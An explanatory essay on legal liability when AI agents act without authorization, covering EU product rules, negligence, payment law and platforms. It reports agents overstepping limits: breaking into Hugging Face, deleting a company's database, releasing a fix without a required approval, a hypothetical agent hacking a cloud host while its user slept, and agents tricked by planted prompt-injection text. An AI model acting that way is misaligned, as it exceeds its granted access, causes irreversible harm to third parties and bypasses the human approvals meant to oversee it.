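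These rules address the Future of Life Institute's complaint that victims "can't prove what they can't see", but they help only some victims. The Directive compensates people, not companies. It covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), property damage and loss of data, but not property used exclusively for professional purposes or data used for professional purposes. Pure economic loss does not give anyone a claim under the Directive.

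The bracket supplier, PocketOS and Hugging Face are companies, so none of them could have used it. Heyneman and Jason Yeh, whose assistant made the $200 dinner booking, are people, but they lost only money. The maintainer whom an agent attacked online would need a medically recognized injury, since harm to his reputation is not enough. A better claimant would be a homeowner whose pipes burst because their agent turned off the heating in January.

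The Directive doesn't provide strict liability for most of the business losses that agents cause, though its supporters might expect it to. Victims can still bring claims under each country's ordinary contract and negligence law.

### Unseen uses, careless deployers and open models

Developers object that they can't see what each customer does with an agent. Herbosch writes that AI produces outcomes neither its developers nor its deployers can fully anticipate. The developer of the purchasing agent might not know whether a customer gave the agent access to $500 or $5 million. But insurers charge for risks without predicting each accident, and a developer could likewise estimate losses across all its customers. It could charge more for agents with larger spending limits, or cap the limits itself. This approach works less well for a general-purpose model, because the developer may not know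 which tools customers have connected to it.

If developers paid for everything, deployers would have less reason to protect their passwords. A court can reduce this problem by cutting the damages a careless deployer can recover, or by making the deployer contribute to what the developer pays a victim. The AI LEAD Act's provision for dismissing deployers early from lawsuits would weaken their incentive to be careful unless courts treated lax security as a form of misuse.

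A strict rule could also favor large companies. Weil's 2025 essay responds to the argument by Kevin Frazier, an AI policy scholar, that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and disadvantage smaller developers. *Liability for AI Harms*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Weil, offers one answer, which is that liability scales with the dangers a company creates. A small firm whose agent sorts recipes would have little to fear. But a small firm that builds a purchasing agent on a large laboratory's model could owe as much for one bad order as the laboratory would, with far less money to pay it. It would be fairer to make the laboratory share liability when its model caused the failure, though the two firms would probably disagree about who was at fault.

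The objection is strongest for developers that release a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download. They can't recall the model, watch how people use it or collect a higher fee for risky uses. Most of the argument for charging developers therefore doesn't apply to them after release, though they could have trained the model more carefully beforehand. The EU Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. But a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects, and that company can still add an approval step.

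Product law is also hard to apply to models that nobody has sold. Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, lists internal deployment and open-source release among the limits on its scope. OpenAI's agents were running in an internal evaluation when they broke into Hugging Face, and the model that entered the Medicare portal was experimental. The EU Directive counts firms that make products for their own use as manufacturers, but it would not compensate a company or a government agency. Weil's approach fits these cases better because it attaches liability to developing a dangerous model, whether or not the developer offers it for sale.

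## The case for charging whoever was careless

How the director's password was stored determines whether the furniture maker or the developer could more easily have prevented the bracket order. A rule that fixes one payer in advance will therefore sometimes charge a firm that couldn't have prevented the loss, and it gives the other firms less reason to be careful.

Negligence law avoids both problems because the court looks at what each party did. IMDA's working group noted that developers have the most control over the model, while firms further down the chain know more about the job. If each pays for the harm its own carelessness caused, each has a reason to take the precautions it controls. In the bracket case, a court might assign 60% of the loss to the furniture maker for leaving the password exposed and 40% to the developer for building an agent that tries any login it finds. Courts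 have long divided losses this way between careless drivers.

The approach also needs no new statute. Most of IMDA's group thought existing contract and negligence law could deal with many cases. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, July 2026) reached a similar conclusion for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. Neither document binds a court, and Solicitors Journal found no decided case directly on point.

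### Duty and breach

A claimant must show that the defendant owed it a *duty of care*. This is hard to establish for unauthorized acts, because an agent with a web browser can harm almost anyone. Singapore's courts ask whether the harm was foreseeable, whether the parties had a close enough relationship, and whether any policy reason counts against a duty. IMDA's group saw a risk that a developer would owe a duty to the whole world. One possible answer is that developers should owe a duty because they sell agents for use at scale and the public expects developers to fix security flaws, but that duty would still need a limit.

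The UK taskforce distinguished between developers partly by what they build. According to A&O Shearman, the developer of a narrow application may owe a duty of care if it should have known that errors were likely, hard for users to spot and harmful. The developer of a general-purpose model is less exposed because its uses are harder to foresee. So the firm that built the purchasing agent is more likely to be liable than the laboratory that trained the model inside it. The bracket supplier's loss is purely financial, so in England it would probably also have to show that the defendant had assumed some responsibility towards it.

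If a duty exists, the claimant must show a *breach*, meaning that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person in its position. American lawyers often use a formula from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about an unattended barge. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the loss, *P*, times its size, *L*:

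$$B < P \times L.$$

Suppose moving the director's password to a vault takes $50 of staff time, and leaving it in the folder creates a 1 in 200 chance of a $50,000 order. The expected loss is $250, which is more than the $50 cost of moving the password, so leaving it there is careless. The formula compares the risk only with the cost of the missing precaution. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) predicts that developers will call agents so useful that even large risks are small by comparison. That overall usefulness matters only if the claimant argues that nobody should have released the agent at all.

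Courts will also look at what other firms do. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, expects them to consult industry guidance and examine how the defendant chose and tested its system. A developer that followed a recognized safety standard would have a good defense, though not a complete one. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Hand held tugboat owners liable for lacking radios that would have warned them of a storm, even though most tugs had none. An essay in Noema is more pessimistic about current law, arguing that a developer that did all the standard testing would probably escape liability for a scam run on its model, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were likely to fail.

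A firm's knowledge can therefore matter a great deal. Mukherjee and Chang point out that the law expects more care from experts, and that a company's internal safety reports can prove it foresaw a danger. OpenAI's records show that on-call staff let suspicious agent activity continue after an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Those records would be strong evidence for a claimant. But using such records against firms could lead them to write less down, so courts would also have to treat a failure to test as careless.

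Yao proposes a more specific test for developers, the Reasonable Agent Standard. An agent would meet it only if its interface and architecture enforced the checks that people expect when they plan something together. One permission prompt during setup would do little to meet the standard if the agent then ran for weeks. A user who had a meaningful review screen but knowingly switched the agent to autonomous mode could bear more of the blame.

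### Whether the precaution would have worked

A claimant must also prove *causation*, usually by showing that the loss would not have happened without the breach. An AI agent may act differently each time it receives the same instructions, so nobody can be certain what it would have done with one more safeguard. Herbosch compares this uncertainty to medical malpractice, where it is often unclear whether proper treatment would have saved the patient.

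AI has one advantage over medicine, which is that an expert can rerun the event. The UK taskforce suggested simulations that compare different inputs or guardrails. Suppose an expert gives the purchasing agent the bracket task 1,000 times without an approval step, and it misuses the director's login in 40 runs. With the step, unauthorized orders go through in only 10. The chance that the step would have prevented this order is roughly

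$$\frac{40-10}{40}=75\%,$$

which is enough under the civil standard of more likely than not. If 25 orders still went through, the figure would be 37.5% and the claim would fail, even though omitting the step had raised the risk by 60%. The experiment also requires the original model, which the developer may have withdrawn.

English courts relaxed the rule in *Fairchild* (2002), where workers had inhaled asbestos at several jobs and nobody could show scientifically which exposure caused their cancer. Proof that each employer had materially increased the risk was enough. A&O Shearman note that courts have not applied this outside personal injury, so the bracket supplier shouldn't count on it. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) describes another exception, for several breaches that together cause one harm although none was necessary or sufficient by itself. The supplier wouldn't need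 that exception if either a secure password or an approval step would have stopped the order, because each omission would then pass the ordinary test.

A defendant might still argue that the agent's own decision broke the chain of causation. The taskforce answered by comparing the agent to a child. According to Mandagere, a child's limited autonomy does not usually break the chain, even when the child acts deliberately.

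### Foreseeable harm from unforeseeable acts

Even a careless defendant does not pay for losses that are too *remote*. The usual legal test is whether the type of harm was foreseeable, and how it happened does not matter. Developers and deployers will often say that nobody could have predicted what the agent did, but under this test that alone does not make the loss too remote.

The leading case is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went exploring, a lamp fell into the hole, and an explosion badly burned one of them. The explosion was not foreseeable, but burns from a paraffin lamp were, so the Post Office was liable. By contrast, in *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a company that spilled oil into Sydney Harbour did not have to pay for a wharf that burned down, because it could have foreseen pollution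 but not fire.

IMDA's group applied the distinction between the type of harm and its method to a trading agent that steals from other people's accounts. The deployer might not foresee theft but would foresee financial loss, if only from bad trades, so it could be liable. That conclusion seems too quick, because bad trades lose the deployer's or its clients' money, while theft harms strangers. Nearly everything a trading agent does is foreseeable if the type of harm is "financial loss", but much less is if the type is "loss to strangers through theft". The case may depend on how broadly the judge describes the harm, and the group accepted that the line between type and method can be a fine one.

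Some members went further and argued that because everyone knows agents behave unpredictably, the unpredictability is foreseeable. In their view, anyone who gives an agent a browser and lets it choose its own steps has accepted the risk. Others replied that this reasoning would make every harm foreseeable, when a defendant has to be able to foresee some particular type of harm.

Published incidents have made it easier to argue that an agent's unauthorized actions were foreseeable. In one reported incident, an agent needed the head of engineering to approve a bug fix, but he was off work in another time zone, so it found a workaround and released the fix without his approval. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that after such incidents, deployers ought to know that agents can take unauthorized and irreversible actions. Courts judge foreseeability as of the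 time of the breach. A firm that deployed an agent in 2024 could plausibly call a break-in unforeseeable, but a firm that deploys one after the Hugging Face attack will have a much harder time arguing that.

### Alice's agent and the cloud host

IMDA's group tested these rules on the hypothetical in which Alice's agent hacks a cloud host to book a class. Company Y sells the agent as a personal assistant. Its terms forbid illegal uses, make users responsible for whatever the agent does, and warn that it may act unexpectedly. Alice has given the agent a link to a document with her contact and card details, stored at cloud host Z. With every new task, she tells it to ask before it buys anything or opens sensitive data that she hasn't already authorized.

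Z has industry-standard security, but the agent breaks in anyway. The hack prolongs Z's maintenance outage and exposes the documents of other customers, some of whom become victims of identity theft. According to its written reasoning, the agent didn't consult Alice first because she was asleep and the class might fill up.

| Party | What reasonable care might have required |
|---|---|
| Model developer | Training the model to follow instructions and avoid illegal acts; disclosing known weaknesses |
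| Provider of the browser tool | Perhaps blocking sites known to be harmful; the tool itself worked properly |
| Company Y | Testing for unsafe behavior; adding approval features; disclosing remaining risks |
| Alice | Telling the agent to ask first, which she did; perhaps watching it work |
| Cloud host Z | Industry-standard security, which it had |

Under negligence, Z and its customers could easily recover nothing. The group generally agreed that harm to them was foreseeable, but doubted that Y's relationship with them was close enough to create a duty of care. Alice would only have to be as careful as a reasonable non-technical user, and watching an assistant constantly would be a heavy burden. Better instructions might not have helped, since the agent apparently disregarded the ones it had. Hacking was also arguably too abnormal an escalation from booking a class. The break-in could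 have happened even if each firm had taken reasonable care.

The result would change if Y's tests had shown the agent evading approval requests in 3% of runs and Y had released it anyway. Z could then point to a specific failure, but it would still have to show that Y owed it a duty.

Under strict liability, Z and its customers could claim against any firm in a defined group, such as the model developer, Y and the deployer. The firms would then split the bill according to how much control each had. Some members liked this because it spares victims a long technical dispute. Others thought it would make users careless and treat firms that invested in safety the same as firms that didn't. But careful firms had also accepted the risk of an unpredictable product. Possible compromises included capping damages, restricting strict liability to high-risk uses, and limiting how many steps a victim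 could be from the agent. A one-step limit might cover Z but not its customers.

The UK taskforce sounded more confident that somebody would be liable. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes it as saying that liability for an AI's autonomous acts is "highly likely" for developers, deployers or both, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". If hacking is now a foreseeable kind of act for an agent, Y would find it hard to avoid liability.

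However, that exception concerns the kind of act, while the rule in *Hughes* concerns the type of harm. This favors defendants, because an agent can cause a familiar harm by a very strange act. Despite its confidence, the taskforce thought courts might struggle to impose liability for highly autonomous systems without developing the law, according to A&O Shearman.

The taskforce also identified an exception that IMDA's group did not apply to Alice's case. Some duties are *non-delegable*, meaning that whoever owes them is responsible for the result even if they chose their contractors and tools carefully. A hospital that harms a patient with a faulty diagnostic AI can be liable on this basis and then seek a contribution from the developer. But courts recognize few such duties, and a cloud host would probably not be owed one.

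### California and the autonomy defense

On 13 October 2025, California's governor approved *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which stops defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defense. At least one lawsuit already relies on it. Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant can still offer any other defense, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

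The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis written for lawmakers, calls the bill largely preemptive because no court had tested the defense that an AI acted autonomously. In its example, a company skips safety tests on navigation software, which then accelerates into a closed road and injures a pedestrian. The company can't blame the software's "decision", but the pedestrian still has to prove that the company's testing or design was at fault. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the bill risked creating strict liability and eliminated arguments about foreseeability and user error. The final text preserves those arguments, which addresses much of the objection.

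According to the analysis, the bill forecloses the argument that an AI acted unforeseeably, yet the statute expressly allows evidence about foreseeability. A court could reconcile the two by barring defendants from blaming the AI itself but letting them argue that they could not have foreseen what it did. The developer of the purchasing agent could not argue that the agent is the real cause because it chose to use the password, but could still argue that the agent had never used a found login in 100,000 test orders and that the furniture maker should have secured the password. On that reading, the statute removes a weak excuse and leaves the rest of negligence law much as it was.

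### When everyone was careful

Negligence law makes no one pay for an accident that happens despite reasonable care. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that under English law, the injured party generally bears the loss unless someone was at fault or gave a contractual warranty. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that agents will make such cases more common. Tort law can usually find a responsible party if the user controls the system closely or the developer can foresee what it will do, but an autonomous agent reduces both control and foresight.

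Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting of the UK statement, acknowledged the problem of "liability gaps", according to Law Gazette. He observed that somebody always decides to deploy the AI, and that in most real examples that decision is the cause of the harm. A court could hold that it was in itself careless to give live credentials to an agent that nobody could adequately control. That would close part of the gap, but if using agents is reasonable in general, some careful users will still cause losses, and the victims will have no claim in negligence.

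Supporters of the fault rule can reply that the same is true of careful drivers in many places, and that victims can insure themselves. This reply is more convincing for a company like Z than for a stranger whose identity was stolen. It also assumes that a court will have the evidence to tell a careful defendant from a careless one.

### Proof that the defendant controls

The bracket supplier does not have the agent's logs, the developer's test results or the furniture maker's instructions. Some members of IMDA's group thought it nearly impossible for a claimant to identify what went wrong inside a machine-learned system, since the fault might lie in the quantity or labelling of its training data. Others thought courts could handle such cases, as they do with other complicated products.

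A claimant can avoid some of this difficulty by leaving the model's behavior out of its case. If the supplier can prove that the password was in a shared folder and that no order needed approval, it doesn't have to explain why the agent used the password. It still needs records to prove those facts, and it may not be able to get them until it has started an expensive lawsuit.

English courts have a partial remedy. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), an employer had failed to measure noise levels on its ships, which made it difficult to prove that noise had damaged a worker's hearing. The Court of Appeal held that a judge should view the worker's evidence benevolently and the employer's critically, because the employer's breach had caused the difficulty. The UK taskforce suggested that courts might do the same when a developer should have recorded an AI system's inputs but didn't.

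This helps only if the defendant had a duty to keep the record. IMDA's group therefore raised record-keeping requirements and legal presumptions as possible reforms. The two could work well together if a statute required firms to log each instruction, tool call and approval, and required a firm that failed to produce the log to prove that it had taken care. The EU's product liability rules already contain presumptions of this kind, and Yao would draw conclusions against whoever controlled the missing log. The burden should fall on that party because a small deployer may have no access to records on the developer's servers.

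A presumption can also be wrong, since a careful firm may lose its logs in a server failure or the agent may delete them. Letting the firm rebut the presumption with other evidence is fairer than making it pay automatically, but it brings back some of the cost the presumption was meant to avoid.

### Agents that outsiders trick

When text planted by an outsider causes the bracket order, the supplier may still want to sue the firms that built or ran the agent. The UK taskforce thought developers and deployers were unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse of AI, unless the system was obviously dangerous or they had the power to prevent the misuse and should have used it. It compared the developer of a general-purpose system to a manufacturer of knives.

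The comparison to a criminal who buys a knife is weaker for prompt injection, because someone who plants instructions is using another firm's agent and credentials. *Stansbie v Troman* (1948) is a closer case. A decorator working alone in a house left the door unlocked when he went out for wallpaper, and a thief stole the owner's jewelry. The decorator had to pay, because keeping thieves out was the reason to lock the door. Spending caps and approval steps similarly exist partly to stop manipulated agents, so an attacker's involvement shouldn't excuse a firm that carelessly omitted them. A firm that had sensible safeguards but faced a new kind of attack would have a much better defense.

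Courts can also reduce a victim's damages if the victim was careless. Mishcon de Reya give the taskforce's example of a driver who follows an AI-planned route knowing it is hazardous. Enyo Law add that courts are less likely to blame a consumer than a business. If the supplier had noticed the order was ten times the size of the quote request and started cutting anyway, it might lose a third of its claim.

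The attacker's share is a bigger problem, because attackers are often impossible to find. Suppose a court assigns 80% of the blame to the attacker, 15% to the furniture maker and 5% to the developer. If each owes only its own share, the supplier collects $10,000 of its $50,000. Under joint and several liability, it can collect the full amount from either firm. Otherwise, careless firms pay less because a criminal exploited their carelessness, though full liability does seem harsh on a developer that was 5% to blame. Under the American Law Institute's restatement on apportionment (2000), a party that negligently fails to protect someone from a deliberate wrong is liable for the wrongdoer's share as well as its own.

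## The case for charging platforms and payment providers

The marketplace that took the bracket order is easier to find than an attacker, and it was well placed to stop the order. It saw a $50,000 order from the finance director's account, which may never have bought steel before. It could have held the order overnight and phoned the director, with little inconvenience to anyone. It also knew about the order before the furniture maker did, and the developer might never have found out.

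A platform handles an unauthorized act while someone can still stop it. In Desai and Riedl's example, an agent tries to buy a book priced at $24 million, and the user's bank declines the payment. They add that other firms can turn away an agent that causes too many returns or *chargebacks*, which are refunds that a card network takes from the merchant. The Market Access Rule already requires stockbrokers to check orders before they reach an exchange.

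Like developers, platforms can spread losses across many transactions. If one agent purchase in 10,000 exceeded its limit, by an average of $100, a card network could cover every overspend by adding one cent to each agent purchase. A network that had to pay would also have a reason to look for the agents that overspend, and it could compare their behavior across thousands of merchants. Payments are a good test of this argument because the law already has detailed rules on who pays for an unauthorized transfer.

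### Lending a card in the United States

Regulation E, a federal rule, covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. According to the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a consumer who reports an unauthorized transfer within two days of discovering it loses at most $50. The loss is capped at $500 if the consumer reports it within 60 days, and is uncapped after that. The bank must prove that the consumer authorized a disputed transfer.

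These limits do little to protect a consumer who lends someone a card. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a consumer who gives another person a card or password and permission to make transfers is fully liable if that person exceeds the permission. The consumer stops being liable for new transfers only after telling the bank that the person may no longer make them.

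Regulation Z normally caps a credit cardholder's liability at $50, but the cap applies only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. The CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12* treats someone who borrows a card and exceeds the cardholder's permission in the same way as Regulation E does. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), Robert Martin lent his card to a business colleague and, he claimed, told him not to charge more than $500. According to Quimbee's *Martin v. American Express, Inc*, the next bill was for about $5,300. The Alabama court refused to apply the $50 cap, and a Louisiana court followed that decision in *Cities Service Co. v. Pailet*.

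A cardholder can also lose the cap by not checking its statements. In *DBI Architects, P.C. v. American Express Travel-Related Services Co., Inc.*, a company's accounting manager ran up personal charges on the company's account. A federal appeals court held that the company had given her apparent authority by repeatedly paying the bills without objecting. A deployer that never reads its agent's card statements could lose the cap in the same way.

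The results change if the agent uses a card number that nobody gave it. When someone without authority orders goods online using only the number and other details on the card, the issuer can't charge the cardholder anything, even on a business card. If the purchasing agent had paid for the brackets with a card number from the shared folder, the furniture maker might owe the card issuer nothing, and the supplier would probably lose the payment through a chargeback. But payment law often settles only who holds the money during a dispute. The supplier could still sue for the price, and the rules on authority would decide that claim.

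Businesses that pay by wire have less protection. If a bank and its customer have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorized it (Goodwin, *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, 2026).

### Can software be the borrower?

Regulation E's exception for lent cards applies when a consumer gives the card to a "person," defined as a human being or an organization. Arguing that an AI agent is neither doesn't help the consumer, because a transfer counts as unauthorized only if "a person other than the consumer" initiated it. If the agent is just a tool, the consumer arguably initiated the transfer. If the company that runs the agent initiated it, that company is a person to whom the consumer gave the card, so the exception applies.

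Goodwin treats the matter as largely settled in the bank's favor, but the Consumer Bankers Association calls the exception's application to AI agents "unclear, at best". The association's doubts deserve some weight because its members would save money if the exception applied. Regulators could settle the question with a new official comment, but the association thinks federal action is unlikely soon.

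A more promising argument for the consumer is that the agent's provider is a financial institution. Regulation E defines the term to include a company that issues an access device and agrees with a consumer to provide electronic transfers. An AI company that gives its users a virtual card and contracts to make payments for them might qualify. Under the regulation's official comments, a consumer owes nothing for an erroneous transfer by a financial institution's employee. It would be odd if that rule no longer applied when the institution replaced the employee with software.

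### Consent in Britain, the European Union and Singapore

The test in American law is whether the consumer handed over the card, while the test in UK and EU law is whether the payer consented to the payment in the form agreed with the bank or other payment provider. The UK and EU test gives the consumer a better argument, because permission to spend $200 is not obviously consent to a payment of $2,000. The provider can answer that it received consent in the agreed form and did not know about the limit.

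If a payment was unauthorized, the provider must refund it unless it proves that the customer acted deceptively or was grossly negligent in following security requirements, according to Addleshaw Goddard. Customers must also take reasonable steps to protect their credentials. Ashurst warns that rules and contracts may forbid customers to share those credentials with an outside AI provider. A bank might therefore argue that giving an agent a card number is grossly negligent. That would be harsh on a customer who used a popular shopping assistant as its maker intended, but less so on one who gave a password to an experimental program.

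*When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* (Coyle, 2026) also examines strong customer authentication, the requirement to confirm a payer's identity in at least two ways. For online payments, the confirmation must usually be tied to a specific amount and payee. If the user sees "$2,000" on a phone and approves it, the bank has a good defense. That check is lost if the agent can approve payments alone or if the bank exempts the agent from the requirement.

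Another European rule that might help gives payers eight weeks to reclaim a card payment if the authorization didn't state the exact amount and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected. The rule suits hotel and car rental bills, where the final amount is unknown at the start. An authorization of "up to $200" doesn't state an exact amount either, although the airline would point out that the agent accepted an exact fare at checkout.

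Guidelines from Singapore's central bank treat a payment as unauthorized if it was made without the user's knowledge and consent, either of which can be implied. Under the same guidelines, users should not disclose access codes to others, so an agent's user faces much the same argument as in Europe. For cards, a chargeback can move the loss to the merchant, but the Singapore Small Claims Tribunals' *2026 SGSCT 11* (2026) notes that a merchant can shift it back by proving secure authentication. That case involved scammers, but an agent that passes every security check would give the merchant the same defense.

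None of these rules was written for agents. Pinsent Masons find it unclear whether the consumer, developer, payment provider or merchant is liable under UK law. In its July 2026 consultation, the government asks whether the rules on consent and liability need to change, according to Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*. Freshfields (2026) suggest that regulators might copy the UK scheme for people whom fraudsters trick into sending money, in which the sending and receiving providers split the refund equally, up to £85,000. In the ticket example, however, nobody committed fraud, and the airline's bank did nothing that would justify making it pay half the refund.

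### What a payment mandate records

Card networks and technology companies are building systems to record what the user allowed. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a user who won't be present for the purchase can sign an *intent mandate* with conditions such as a maximum price. A user who is present signs off on the actual items and total. The signature is cryptographic, so a bank can check later whether anyone altered the mandate. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) describes the protocol as a way to prove authorization, which is often the first thing in dispute.

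Visa requires companies that let users pay through AI agents to register with the network. According to Goodwin, they must also authenticate the user's instruction, enforce transaction controls that match its scope, and keep records. A company that ignores these rules risks fines from the network. Following them doesn't protect it from a customer's claim that the agent exceeded its authority. That claim falls under ordinary contract and agency principles.

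The card networks Visa, Mastercard and American Express all have frameworks for agent purchases, but who bears the losses remains largely undecided, according to Suresh's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*. A Visa executive told Fintech News Singapore that these purchases should stay within the existing dispute and chargeback rules. American Express went further in 2026 and committed to covering erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network, according to Evotek's *Who Is Liable When AI Goes Shopping?*. That is close to the rule that supporters of platform liability want, although a company can withdraw a voluntary promise.

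### A $200 limit and a $2,000 ticket

Suppose a consumer gives an agent her payment details and tells it to spend up to $200 on a flight. It buys a $2,000 ticket. The ticket is valid and nonrefundable, and neither the bank nor the airline knew about the limit.

| How she paid | Who probably bears the extra $1,800 | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| US debit card | The consumer | She had already told the bank to stop the agent's payments, or the agent's provider counts as a financial institution |
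| US credit card | The consumer | The agent found the card number without her giving it access |
| UK or EU card | Unclear: the payment provider if she consented only to $200 | The provider proves gross negligence |
| Singapore card | Unclear, but often the consumer | The issuer accepts that she did not consent |
| American Express, registered agent | American Express | The company decides that the purchase was not an error |

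In the first two rows, the networks' voluntary promises of zero liability might not help her, because they cover only unauthorized transactions and the issuer can say that she authorized the agent. She could dispute the purchase under Regulation Z as goods or services that she didn't accept or that the merchant didn't deliver as agreed, but this claim is weak because the airline delivered the ticket the agent bought. Goodwin worries that consumers who dislike an agent's choice will use such disputes anyway and that merchants will end up paying.

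The loss may also be smaller than $1,800. US airlines generally must let customers cancel within 24 hours if they booked directly at least a week before the flight. If she cancels in time, the airline can resell the seat and nobody loses much. But if she takes the flight, she has benefited from the payment, which makes it much harder to call the payment unauthorized.

Her remaining option is to claim against the company that provided the agent. Participants at the Consumer Bankers Association's 2025 symposium doubted that many consumers would bring such small claims, partly because terms of service often require arbitration and prevent class actions. Hiring a lawyer to recover $1,800 would cost more than $1,800. A bank refund is much cheaper, and the bank or network can pursue the developer for thousands of such losses at once.

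### When a cloud host is at fault

No equivalent of Regulation E protects a business whose agent deletes its data. In cases like the PocketOS deletion, a cloud host's liability will depend mostly on its contract with the customer and on whether it took reasonable care, for instance in designing its access credentials and delete commands.

A host is more clearly at fault if it doesn't tell customers what a credential can do, or if every credential it issues can delete everything, so that a customer who needs a program to restart one server must also let it delete all the others. If the host offers clearly labeled, narrow credentials and the customer picks the most powerful one for convenience, most of the fault is the customer's.

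Instant deletion raises a similar question of cost. Suppose customers delete 10,000 storage volumes a year, and keeping each one for another seven days costs the host $2.50, or $25,000 a year in total. If one deletion in 5,000 is a mistake that costs the customer $50,000, mistaken deletions cost $100,000 a year. A delay that let customers reverse three-quarters of them would save $75,000 a year, so a host that omitted it would look careless. Some customers need to erase data at once, perhaps for privacy reasons, but the host could require a separate permission for that.

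IMDA's group observed that the tools an agent calls are usually deterministic code, even when the model that chooses them isn't. A seven-day hold on deletions therefore works without the host needing to know whether the agent misread an instruction or ignored one.

Hosts have a better excuse when a customer's agent uses their servers to attack someone else. They may see only encrypted traffic, and few customers want a host that reads their data. But once a victim complains, the host can investigate and suspend the account. A host that does nothing for a week after a credible complaint is much easier to blame than one that failed to detect the attack.

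### Could a platform know the limit?

In the ticket example, the bank saw a valid card and a plausible fare. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that banks may have little visibility into agents that other companies build. If platforms had to pay whenever an agent exceeded instructions they couldn't see, their easiest response would be to ban agents. Amazon has already gone to court to keep Perplexity's shopping agent off its site, and Goodwin notes that banks can restrict or forbid agents' use of their cards.

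Developers might also move their customers away from cards. Card networks fund their protections partly through merchant fees, and some crypto and AI companies are building cheaper payment systems. An agent that looks for the lowest price could choose one of those, and its user might discover only after a mistake that no refund was available. A liability rule that covered only cards could encourage this shift.

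Supporters of platform liability reply that platforms can use software to check what the user permitted. Blycha and colleagues describe a bank's payments agent and a corporate customer's treasury agent that settle payments with each other, though neither can read the paper documents that limit their authority. *Policy Cards* (2025) proposes putting such limits in a machine-readable file, with rules for when a bank's agent may pay and when it must ask a person. Singapore's central bank wants banks to check an agent's identity, permissions and risk limits before a payment, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*.

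This largely answers the objection for simple limits. If the bank receives a signed mandate for $200, its software can reject a $2,000 charge, and a bank that pays anyway should bear the extra $1,800. A bank that received no mandate would have a good defense, unless it had refused to accept mandates in order to keep that defense. The mandate should go to the bank rather than the airline, since an airline that knows the customer will pay up to $200 has little reason to offer a $140 fare.

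Other instructions are harder to write down. In an example from Goodwin, an agent books a connecting flight within every stated limit but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. No bank could be expected to catch that. An agent might also record the wrong limit, such as by turning "5,000 max" into 5,000 brackets, so the user should approve the mandate on a screen that the agent doesn't control.

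A mandate would not have stopped the original bracket order either. It would have limited the purchasing agent's own account, but the order came through the finance director's login, which had no limit of that kind. To catch it, the marketplace would have had to notice that software was using a human's account, or ask the director to confirm an unusually large purchase.

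## The case for leaving the loss with the victim

The supplier keeps the loss if the marketplace had no reason to question the bracket order and the supplier can't prove a claim against the furniture maker or the developer. Common-law courts start from this position. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a US Supreme Court justice, wrote in *The Common Law* (1881) that "loss from accident must lie where it falls". He reasoned that because lawsuits are slow and expensive, the state should shift a loss only when that brings a clear benefit.

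Unsettled law also tends to leave losses with victims. A victim who sues has to prove its case, and for now it has to pay lawyers to find out whether it has a valid claim.

### What victims can do for themselves

Victims can often reduce a loss more cheaply than anyone else. When PocketOS lost its live database and its own backups, it recovered the data from its cloud provider's disaster backups, which the agent hadn't reached, according to Wilk Auslander's *AI and the Law Series overview*. PocketOS could have recovered the data sooner if it had kept a separate copy under its own control.

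Suppose a separate backup costs $1,200 a year and would cut the loss from a deleted database from $200,000 to $10,000. The backup is worth buying if the chance of a deletion is more than about 1 in 158 a year. That chance can include losses from fires, ransomware attacks and employees' mistakes as well as from agents, since the backup helps after any of them.

Some precautions are available only to the victim. A developer can't patch a stranger's servers or cancel a stranger's stolen passwords. Hugging Face, for example, replaced two stolen credentials before it knew whose agents had taken them. Victims who expected full repayment might do less of this work.

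But a court can encourage precautions without refusing the claim, by reducing a careless victim's damages. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, shows that the rules vary widely among American states. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, a victim who was even 1% at fault recovers nothing. Twelve states reduce the damages by the victim's share of the fault. Another 33 do the same, but the victim recovers nothing once that share reaches a cutoff, which is 50% in ten of them and 51% in the rest.

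By that count, a victim who was half to blame for a $100,000 loss would collect $50,000 in 35 states and nothing in 14 others and the District of Columbia. (South Dakota has its own rule.) Haykel worries that developers will often be able to blame users for at least half of what an agent did. In the 14 states and the District, a victim who used one bad password could therefore bear the whole loss.

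### Lawsuits and useful agents

In February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of *Washington Post* reporter Geoffrey Fowler's money on eggs. Fowler had logged it into his grocery account but hadn't authorized a purchase. That loss is too small to justify hiring a lawyer, and even a much larger claim can cost more to litigate than it is worth. If the bracket supplier and the developer each spent $30,000 on lawyers and experts, they would spend $60,000 deciding who should bear a $50,000 loss.

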